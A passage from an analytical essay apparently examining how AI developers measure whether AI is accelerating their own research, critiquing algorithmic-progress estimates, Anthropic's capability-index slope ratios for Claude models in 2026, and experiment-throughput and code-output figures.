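| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, pretraining only | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index, most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index, most efficient recipes | 9x | 3x to 40x |
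| MIRI, 2025 | Capability index, least compute at each level | 16x (median) | 2x to 200x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, all training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals, some are spreads across model families, and the last two are personal judgements (MIRI's is centred on 20x).

In all the estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they track different models. A company that trains a small model to match last year's leading model can use the leading model's published methods or train on its outputs. The least compute used to reach a given capability therefore falls faster than the efficiency of leading models improves. The rows on the most capable models are more relevant to a claim about a leading developer's research.

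The estimate also depends on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, on image recognition, explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute. If early methods could hardly reach the target with any amount of compute, algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the progress. Developers can also train for benchmarks, so efficiency on benchmarks may rise faster than efficiency at the work people want done.

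Post-training is hard to include because developers rarely publish how much compute it takes. The main estimate Epoch AI found for its rate of progress was 3x a year, from Anthropic, which called the figure informal and did not explain its reasoning.

Even total training compute is often an outsider's guess, and errors in it can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, distorts the figures in a similar way. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. The Rosetta Stone study excludes distilled models for this reason, but outsiders don't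 always know which models are distilled.

### Why the date is a poor stand-in for algorithms

A regression can separate scale from time only if some models are unusually large or unusually small for their year. In practice, budgets, training text and methods have all grown together. To see the difficulty, take only the text term of the augmented law, with no floor, and write it in logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀)

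If every developer's training text grows fourfold a year, ln D rises by ln 4, about 1.39, each year, and ln L falls by 1.39 × β + β_year. The data determine only this total, so β and β_year can't be estimated separately. For example, if loss falls by about 10% a year, β values of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 fit the data equally well, but they imply that algorithms improve 7x, 3x and 1.8x a year, respectively.

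Statisticians call this collinearity. The problem is less extreme with real models, which scatter around the trend, but Ho and colleagues list it among their study's limitations. Because of this problem, the Rosetta Stone study estimated k within families, where the recipe is constant and only scale varies.

Gundlach and colleagues raise a related objection. The compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1x a year, so when an algorithm's compute savings depend on scale, the date coefficient partly measures that growth.

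*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes another problem, which more data would not solve. The augmented law assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But some have better methods than others, and a developer can learn how good its methods are from small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run. The scale of the run then depends on the quality of the developer's methods, which the regression can't observe.

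The bias can go either way. If developers with better methods also train on more text, the regression attributes some of the gains from those methods to scale and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods let developers succeed with smaller training runs, it overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the unobserved quality of the methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much quality is assumed to vary.

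Some evidence suggests that the estimate of 2.8x a year was too high. Controlled experiments that hold methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas the regression gave about 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress is β_year divided by β, so the regression may overstate it by a factor of about nine. Correcting for this would reduce the 2.8x to about 1.1x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two studies differ in many other ways, and Ho's team had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. A rate of 1.1x would also be hard to reconcile with the retraining experiments, which found gains of around 1.6x a year even at small scale.

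### Falling prices

News that AI is getting cheaper usually concerns the price of an answer from a finished model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. A score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

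A fall in the price of an answer can't stand in for a fall in training compute. The price depends on how many operations the model performs, what each operation costs on current chips and the seller's markup. It falls when chips improve or a competitor forces a price cut, even if nobody has found a better way to train a model. The two costs can also move in opposite directions, as when a developer trains a smaller model for much longer and so spends more on training but less on each answer.

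*The Price of Progress* (2025), also by Gundlach's group, tries to remove the other influences. The group looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 8-month halving time and a guess by Dario Amodei of "maybe ~4x/year". The three figures are close, but the 3x is for the cost of running models and the 8 months is for the compute used to train them, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

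### One developer with ten models

A single developer may have ten comparable models. The augmented law has at least three unknowns (a constant, a coefficient for scale and a coefficient for time), and testing for a speed-up adds a fourth. Ten data points are very few for estimating four unknowns, even if scale and time were unrelated.

Within one company, log compute and date are probably closely correlated. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those figures are for total compute spending, so training compute may have grown less steadily. If the correlation between log compute and date were 0.95, the uncertainty in the time coefficient would be about 3.2 times as large as with no correlation, and offsetting that would take about ten times as many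 models.

The more promising approach is the one from the Rosetta Stone study, which takes k from elsewhere. For each period, the growth rate of the compute multipliers is then

(yearly growth of the score) / k − (yearly growth of ln F)

Suppose a developer's score rises by 0.5 a year before some date and by 0.75 a year after it, while its training compute grows fourfold a year throughout. If k is between 0.12 and 0.20, the range across the LLaMA families, the earlier rate of algorithmic progress could be anywhere from 3x to 16x a year. The speed-up is much less uncertain, because progress after the date is between about 1.75 and 2.1 times as fast on a log scale. An outsider with a poor estimate of k can therefore still make a useful estimate of a change in pace.

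An error in the compute figures distorts the estimate more. If training compute actually grew eightfold a year after the date, the speed-up at the average k is 1.5 instead of 1.9. Outsiders have to estimate training compute for most closed models, but a developer knows its own exactly. It also knows how much compute went into reinforcement learning, generating training text and any larger teacher model. Chan and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to track how a company distributes its compute.

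Developers train many smaller, unreleased versions of a recipe before the final one. Researchers could use these models to estimate k for the developer's own methods instead of borrowing a value from LLaMA. They could also check whether k has changed, since the formula assumes it has not.

Failed runs matter because of the selection problem. The public sees the recipes that worked, usually at a scale the developer chose based on how good it thought they were. A disappointing large run shows how a weaker recipe performs with a lot of compute, and without these runs it is hard to separate the effects of scale and quality. Whitfill suggests assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changed the compute without changing the quality of the methods. One example might be a late chip delivery that forced a developer to shrink a planned run.

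Even a developer's complete records would usually not show how well last year's recipe would have done with this year's compute, because the developer has little commercial reason to train it at that scale. Epoch AI similarly notes that existing data can't show what GPT-4's methods would have achieved with ten times the compute. A developer could do such a run at whatever scale its budget allows, but that would mean returning to the method of comparing recipes by retraining them.

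## Capability indices and the test for a bend in the trend

An outsider who can't retrain a developer's models, and has too few of them for a regression, can still check whether the models are improving faster than before. This requires a measure of capability that works across generations of models. No single benchmark does, because older models score near zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, which get nearly full marks on the tests that separated the older ones. A capability index avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks.

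### Joining benchmarks that no model has taken in full

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory gives every student an ability and every question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between them. In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues applied the formula to AI models and whole benchmarks:

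expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

- C is the model's ability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, which equals the ability of a model that would score 50% on it.
- a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes the difficulty.

With a slope of 1, a model should score 73% on a benchmark if its ability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 12% if it is two units below. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark to be included.

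Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model took only the easy one and scored 50%. A new model took only the hard one and scored 73%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Setting the old model's ability to 0 puts the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the third model's ability at 2, the hard benchmark's difficulty at 2, and the new model's ability at 3. The old and new models never took the same test, but the fit can place them three units apart because the third model took both.

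That distance depends entirely on the scores of the model that took both tests. If that model had scored 40% on the hard benchmark, perhaps because of a formatting error, the new model's estimated ability would be 3.4. When many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, errors like this tend to cancel out.

### Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers models from all the large developers. Anthropic introduced its own version in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). It applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. It counted a model with step-by-step reasoning and the same model without it as two models.

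Anthropic warns against comparing the resulting scores (AECI) directly with the public ones. Only a few models have been run on both internal and external benchmarks, so the two sets of results are only weakly linked, as in the example.

The indices also differ in their mix of tests. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models score higher on an index built only from software benchmarks than on the general ECI, and lower on one built only from mathematics benchmarks. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their general scores. If a company shifts its training towards coding, an index with many coding tests will rise faster than a balanced one.

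Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It kept the tests that its staff regularly track, and concedes that this is also a selection. Outsiders can't try a different selection because the internal results are private. In April even the AECI scores appeared only as a chart, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, uses values read off that chart.

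### Two lines and a breakpoint

To test for acceleration, one plots each model's score against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date T, the breakpoint:

score = c + s₁ × t, up to T

score = c + s₁ × T + s₂ × (t − T), after T

The slope ratio is s₂/s₁. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means the developer now gains twice as many points a year.

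Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring configuration and drops any model that did not beat all its predecessors, which leaves few data points. It then places the breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest one in turn and reports the range of ratios.

The choice makes a large difference. Imagine a developer that releases a model every six months, with scores of 100, 106, 112 and 118, a steady 12 points a year. Three months after the fourth model it releases a fifth, which scores 127. The old trend would have reached only 121 by then. To keep the arithmetic simple, the second line here runs straight from the breakpoint to the latest model:

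| Breakpoint | Points gained since | Time since | Later pace, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth model | 9 | 3 months | 36 | 3.0 |
| Third model | 15 | 9 months | 20 | 1.67 |
| Second model | 21 | 15 months | 16.8 | 1.4 |

The ratio ranges from 1.4 to 3 although the scores are identical in every row. If the latest model stands J points above the old trend, and d years have passed since the breakpoint, then

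slope ratio = 1 + J / (s₁ × d)

A jump of a given size produces a larger ratio the closer the breakpoint is. Results from later models can distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace under the same formula. If the developer returns to its old pace after the jump, J stays the same while d grows, and the ratio falls towards 1. If the pace has changed, J grows along with d and the ratio stays steady.

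Two straight lines are only one way to describe a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and smooth curves such as a quadratic and an exponential. The breakpoint version uses a criterion that penalises extra parameters, so it reverts to a single line when a bend improves the fit too little. Anthropic's procedure has no such step. If progress had been speeding up gradually for years, its test would give a ratio above 1 at any breakpoint, even though nothing in particular happened on that date.

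The trend in the public index has bent upward before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The coding assistants of early 2024 are very unlikely to have doubled the pace of anyone's research, so an index's growth can nearly double without much help from AI.

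That earlier bend also affects the baseline. Anthropic's trend line begins with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, so its "earlier" pace comes almost entirely from the period after the industry had sped up. Claiming that progress has doubled from that pace is therefore stronger than claiming it has doubled from the pace of 2022 and 2023.

### Anthropic's scores during 2026

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the line after that breakpoint covers very little time.

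Anthropic tested the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic describes the ratio as relatively stable when benchmarks or models are left out, but concludes in the same card that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes in data and method. A range of 1.86 to 4.3 fits the second description better.

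Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In the system card, Anthropic fitted a straight line to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a trend of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the line, within the error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old pace. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the formula above turns that lead into a ratio of roughly 3.6. This is close to the 4.3 that Anthropic calculated with a full fit, so that upper figure is mostly the result of dividing a five-month lead by a two-month interval.

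Anthropic then published four more sets of scores, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1:

| New model | Date | AECI | Earlier models, as scored in the same card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | Opus 4.7 at 154.1, Mythos Preview at 158.3 |
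| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | Mythos Preview at 158.9 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | Mythos 5 at 161.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 162.0 | Mythos 5 at 159.5, Opus 5 at 160.7 |

This table has to be read across the rows because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which changes old scores. Mythos 5's score fell by almost two points between July and September, although the model had not changed. On the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a pace of about 11 points a year. Comparing the headline figures from June and September, 161.3 and 162.0, would instead suggest that progress had nearly stopped. Anthropic also changes the set of tests, and used only 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for previous launches.

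Mythos 5 came nine weeks after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, a rate of about 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old trend. Anthropic argued in June that if each model were speeding up work on the next, Mythos 5 should have been further above the trend line than Mythos Preview, but the two were about equally far above it. In July Anthropic saw no further change of slope in Opus 5 but called the evidence inconclusive. By September Anthropic described the jump above the old trend as a one-time upward shift in the line that left its slope unchanged.

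### Three explanations for Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic accepted that the bend was real but denied that AI had caused it. It attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that the models of the time had not helped them significantly. The details are commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shared more of them only with external reviewers. It also pointed out that an index measures past progress. Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself, so if AI caused the bend, it must have been earlier, weaker models, and any effect of Mythos Preview would appear only in its successors.

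The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, although outsiders can't check them. The point about timing is sound, but it means the April ratio could not have shown how much Mythos Preview itself was speeding up research.

Mowshowitz suggests a simpler explanation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*: model size. Opus 4.7 landed almost exactly on the old trend line, so Mythos Preview was probably above it because it was a larger model that could make use of the extra scale. A developer that adds a larger class of model for the first time should see one jump, after which its models improve at the old pace from a higher level. The June and September scores follow this pattern.

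Whether size alone could explain the 5.8-point lead depends on how much larger the training run was, which Anthropic hasn't disclosed. Suppose the company's training compute normally grows fourfold a year and accounts for a third of the 13.6 points, as Greenblatt estimates for larger training runs. Each fourfold increase in compute is then worth about 4.5 points, and the lead would require a run about six times as large as the trend implied. If compute accounts for half of the growth, a run about 3.3 times as large would be enough. Neither is implausible for a new class of model.

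Opus 5 fits this explanation less well. Allowing for the refits, it scored about six points more than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released eight weeks earlier, so the smaller class of models made a similar jump a few months later. Opus 5 may have used a larger training run than its predecessors, or it may have been trained on the outputs of a Mythos model. The methods behind Mythos Preview may also have worked in other models, in which case the jump was partly algorithmic progress.

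Mythos Preview may also have been an outlier partly because of its date. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. An early version was in internal use from 24 February, 19 days after the release of Opus 4.6, but the index counts it from April. A longer delay gives a model more time to improve and makes the ratio smaller for a given score. If the final model had been ready on 24 February, the ratio at the last breakpoint would have been above 10. But Opus 4.6 also had a period of internal use, so a fair comparison requires dating both models the same way. The ratio might then be ordinary, but nobody outside the company has the dates to check.

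The later scores, up to September, favour a single jump. The gains from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 total 4.9 points in just under five months, or about 12 points a year. At double the old pace, the total would have been about 11 points. This evidence is only moderate, because the confidence intervals for these scores are about 7 to 11 points wide. The jump would also not be a one-time event if another followed soon, and METR, which had access to internal data, estimated in November that Anthropic's recent growth was about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

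### Taking out the compute

The index tracks total capability growth, whether from better methods or more training compute. It also rises when a model uses more compute on each answer, because Anthropic records each model's best score across all thinking and effort settings. A slope ratio therefore doesn't measure algorithmic progress unless the contribution of compute has been subtracted.

In the previous section's single-developer example, the slope ratio was 1.5. Algorithmic progress had become about 1.9 times as fast if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, but only 1.5 times as fast if compute had begun to grow eightfold a year.

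Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out a speedup from AI. It reasons that if capability growth as a whole has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up. This holds only if the other drivers of progress stay steady. In September Anthropic wrote that internal use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress. If so, progress would have been slower without those models, and AI can make a large contribution while the slope ratio stays at 1.

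### What a point is worth

A point on the index doesn't necessarily stand for the same amount of capability at 160 as at 130. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters in the formula, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the benchmarks' slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. The position of the scale is therefore a choice, and Epoch AI and Anthropic place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. A model that scores 160 is not "twice as capable" as one that scores 80.

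These choices multiply both slopes by the same factor, so they don't affect the slope ratio, but stretching the scale unevenly can change it. For example, if three models released a year apart have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, progress is steady. Replacing each ability C with e^C, and doing the same to the difficulties, makes the abilities 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so progress in the second year is 2.7 times as fast as in the first. If the formula is rewritten to match, it predicts exactly the same benchmark scores as before, so benchmark data can't show which scale is right.

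*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The essay adds that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. The 2024 speed-up appeared in both the ECI and METR's measure of task length, but the two may agree because they share a flaw, in which case they would not be independent confirmations.

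One response is to convert points into time, as in the statement that Mythos Preview was five months ahead of trend. This works on any scale for scores the old trend has already reached, because stretching the scale moves the model and the trend together. But a new frontier model scores higher than every earlier model, so its lead depends on extending the old trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

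Another approach is to convert the index into the length of the tasks a model can complete, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does. Hours are a real unit, but whether progress appears to speed up still depends on how we measure it. If the limit rises from one hour to two and then to four over equal periods, progress is steady when measured in doublings, but twice as fast in the second period as in the first when measured in hours.

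The case for effective compute is stronger, at least for comparing a developer's progress before and after a date. In the Rosetta Stone study, k is the gain in score from more compute. If k is the same at every score, each extra point corresponds to multiplying compute by the same factor, so twice as many points a year means twice as many doublings of effective compute a year.

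## Experiments completed per researcher and time from idea to result

A capability index can change only when a developer has a new model to test, which may be months after its researchers start working faster. Two internal measures should change sooner. Experiment throughput is the number of experiments completed per researcher in a given time. Cycle time is the time from proposing a research idea to having a result good enough to act on. If an AI agent can write the code for an experiment in an afternoon instead of three days, both could change within weeks.

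Experiments completed per researcher and time from idea to result are intermediate measures, since a team can finish many experiments without learning anything that improves its models. They are mainly useful for locating where a gain is lost. If staff report working four times as fast but experiment throughput hasn't risen, the extra work isn't producing more experiments. If throughput has tripled but compute multipliers are still growing at the old pace, the extra experiments are yielding little.

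### What to count

Throughput depends heavily on what the developer counts as an experiment. A researcher who tries a new optimizer at 20 learning rates has done 20 training runs to test one idea. With an agent to launch and watch the runs, the same researcher might try 200 settings, which raises throughput in runs tenfold but still tests only one idea. Prime Intellect's agents needed about 10,000 runs to beat a speedrun record by 2%. Counting ideas instead of runs avoids most of this inflation.

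If the supply of chips is fixed, a team that doubles its number of experiments has, on average, half as much compute for each one. Results from small experiments can be wrong for large models, so a developer should report small and large experiments separately.

Counting every finished run as a completed experiment would include runs whose results nobody looked at. A stricter rule counts an experiment only when someone has recorded a decision to adopt the idea, drop it or test it at a larger scale. Under that rule, agents can't raise measured throughput just by producing results faster than people can interpret them.

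The definition of a researcher can change the direction of the trend. Suppose a company has 100 research staff, and 60 of them complete 300 experiments in a month. That is 3 per staff member, or 5 per active experimenter. AI agents then make it easy for another 30 of the staff to run a few experiments each, and the total rises to 360. Throughput per staff member rises by 20%, to 3.6, while throughput per active experimenter falls by 20%, to 4.

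To measure cycle time, the developer has to decide when an idea starts. The start could be when someone first writes the idea down, when a team agrees to try it, or when someone begins coding. Ideas often wait for weeks between being written down and being coded, so a measurement that starts at coding misses any change in that wait.

The developer then has to apply the same definitions to the period before AI assistance. Logs of training jobs probably go back far enough to count old runs. Ideas and their starting dates are harder to recover, because someone has to reconstruct them from old documents and messages, and abandoned ideas may have left no record.

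### From experiments to progress

Throughput is one of three factors in algorithmic progress:

progress = experiments × share that succeed × gain per success

Gain here means the logarithm of the compute multiplier, so gains from separate successes can be added. Suppose a team completes 200 experiments a month, 5% of them succeed, and each success reduces the compute needed by about 1%. The ten successes give a total gain of about 10%. With AI agents, the team completes 600 experiments a month, but only 2.5% succeed. If each success is the same size as before, the fifteen successes give a total gain of about 15%. The team completes three times as many experiments but makes only 1.5 times as much progress, because the success rate has halved.

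The success rate should fall if researchers used to test only their best ideas. In this example, the original 200 experiments still produce ten successes, so the 400 extra ones produce five, a success rate of 1.25%, which is a quarter of the original rate. If none of the extra experiments succeeded, the overall rate would fall to a third of its old level, and tripling throughput would add no successes.

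More experiments also produce more false successes. Suppose 1% of useless ideas look good by luck. Then about two of the ten monthly successes before AI were false, and about six of the fifteen afterwards are. Real successes have risen from about eight a month to about nine, so progress is only about 1.1 times as fast. METR saw this problem in its speedrun trials. A developer should count a success only after repeating it.

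The gain per success varies the most. If progress depends as much on a few discoveries as Gundlach and colleagues found, a developer could easily run many experiments in a year without making one of those discoveries. The formula also overstates the total when successes overlap, as they did in the retraining experiments. But it omits the benefit of a failed experiment that keeps the developer from putting a bad idea into an expensive training run.

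AI could raise the success rate if it helped people choose better experiments. Anthropic tested something close to this for its June essay. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with what the researcher did. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that a model can help catch a researcher's mistakes and still be worse than the researcher at choosing what to do. A team that lets agents pick most of the additional experiments should probably expect its success rate to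 fall.

### Published experiment counts

OpenAI has published more about experiments than Anthropic did in its June essay. OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably won't speed up as much as these figures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

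In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it, according to Fortune (2026). A new high alone doesn't show how large the change was, since it could be 5% or 500% above the old one. The figure also depends on who is counted. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, describes the same peak as experiments per "active experimenter", and notes that OpenAI's researcher population includes people in research support roles. Experiments per researcher and experiments per active experimenter can move in opposite directions, as the example of the 100 staff shows.

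Averages may also obscure uneven use of the tools. Fortune reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of compute a day to run agents, compared with more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. If experiments are as unevenly distributed as spending, a few heavy users could account for much of a rise in the average. Publishing the median as well would show whether the typical researcher is completing more experiments.

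OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*, lists research experiments, lines of code changed and OpenAI's version of the ECI under "Outputs". This grouping helps readers compare activity (experiments and code changes) with capability (the ECI), but these are different kinds of output, and more experiments are useful only if they eventually raise the ECI.

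Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. It does not include experiments completed per researcher or time from idea to result among these three measurements. The share of research that AI performs is not a good substitute, because it could rise from 20% to 80% while the number of completed experiments stayed the same. The compute figures would help interpret a change in experiments per researcher by showing whether researchers also had more chips to run experiments on.

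### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known activity figure is about code. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging means adding a change to the company's shared codebase.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code as of May.

The baseline isn't entirely clear, because the same essay first compares today's engineers with the average for 2021 to 2025 and later with 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and the same multiple then represents a larger increase. The figure is also an average per contributor, so it may not describe the typical engineer. A contributor is anyone who has written code in the past twelve months, so the figure can change when occasional contributors start or stop.

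Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. METR similarly says that code production is hard to map to research productivity.

Kwa nevertheless argues that the figure implies a labour uplift of more than 2x. The simplest version of the argument gives the uplift of about 2.8x mentioned at the start. One might object that the estimate depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. If it can't, eight times as much code might be worth very little.

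Kwa's answer is that researchers choose how to spend their time. If extra code were of little use without more of the other work, they would move their time away from coding, and code output would rise eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding enormously more productive. That would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour would explain the same output. The measured output therefore leads to similar answers in both cases:

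| How easily code replaces other work (elasticity of substitution) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poorly) | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (the simplest version) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 (well) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 (very well) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code couldn't replace other work at all, researchers would at most double their code output, however fast AI made them, because they would spend the time saved on other work. Kwa rules this case out because output rose eightfold. The uplift is stable partly because eight happens to be close to the value (about 7.4) where this elasticity hardly affects the result.

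The result is much more sensitive to the share of time people spent coding before AI. Kwa uses one half, roughly the median of what colleagues find reasonable, and admits substantial uncertainty. In the simplest version, the uplift is 8 to the power of that share. If coding took less than a third of researchers' time, the uplift is below 2x (8^(1/3) = 2), even before any discount for code quality. Anthropic could settle what the share was with records of how its staff spent their time in 2024.

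Kwa gives several reasons why the new code may be worth less than the old:

- AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the rough central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84x and 2.08x.
- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this alone gives an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x.
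- People may write code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.
- People may spend time coding with AI because they enjoy it, even when something else would help the research more. This undermines the argument at its base, since the table assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

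These discounts multiply together. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. In Kwa's simplest version, that corresponds to an uplift of about 1.6x.

Code per contributor was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's main reply on wordiness is that it can't explain most of the later increase, because AI was already writing most of the code in the last quarter of 2025 and, in Kwa's experience, newer models are not much wordier. This is a good argument about wordiness, but it doesn't address code of little value, which probably becomes more common as code gets easier to produce. Growth also slowed, from 2.3-fold in one quarter to 1.4-fold in the next, although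 the second-quarter figure came out before the quarter had ended.

Kwa offers a lower limit on the value of low-value code. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a job that would have taken 25 hours by hand has chosen it over an hour of core work, so each of those 25 hours must be worth at least 4% as much as an hour of core coding. This limit is low, and it also depends on people choosing sensibly.

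Opinions outside METR differ just as widely. In a post quoted on Redwood Research's blog, the writer guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it so easy to produce code of very low value. A reader replied that developers at good organisations are responsible for what they submit, so the gain could be that small only if the quality of committed code had gone "way down". The reader would have been surprised by a gain below 4x. Both could be right about quality, because well-written code can still be unnecessary.

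Evidence from outside the AI companies supports caution about counting lines of code. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses a study in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. A release is often not the last step in the process, so the effect on new products may be smaller still.

One alternative is to estimate the work in each code change. In an analysis of engineering effort on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Epoch AI gave three frontier models the description, line counts, commit messages and a sample of the code for each of about 7,500 proposed changes. Each model estimated how many hours the change would take, and Epoch AI used the median. This should reduce the effect of verbose code, since a model that judges well won't assign more hours to a longer version of the same function. But hours still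 measure effort, so a useless dashboard that would take a week to build by hand counts as a week of work.

None of these figures shows how many research ideas Anthropic tested, because much of a company's code goes into products, internal tools and maintenance. Anthropic's own example is a set of more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The fixes were useful, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but they are little evidence of how many experiments the company finished.

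### How long an idea takes

Cycle time is easier to understand when broken into stages. Suppose an idea takes ten days on average, and AI makes coding and analysis five times as fast:

| Stage | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the idea | 1 | 1 |
| Coding | 3 | 0.6 |
| Training run | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis | 1 | 0.2 |
| Review | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6.8 |

The idea now moves from start to finish 1.47 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process:

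speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

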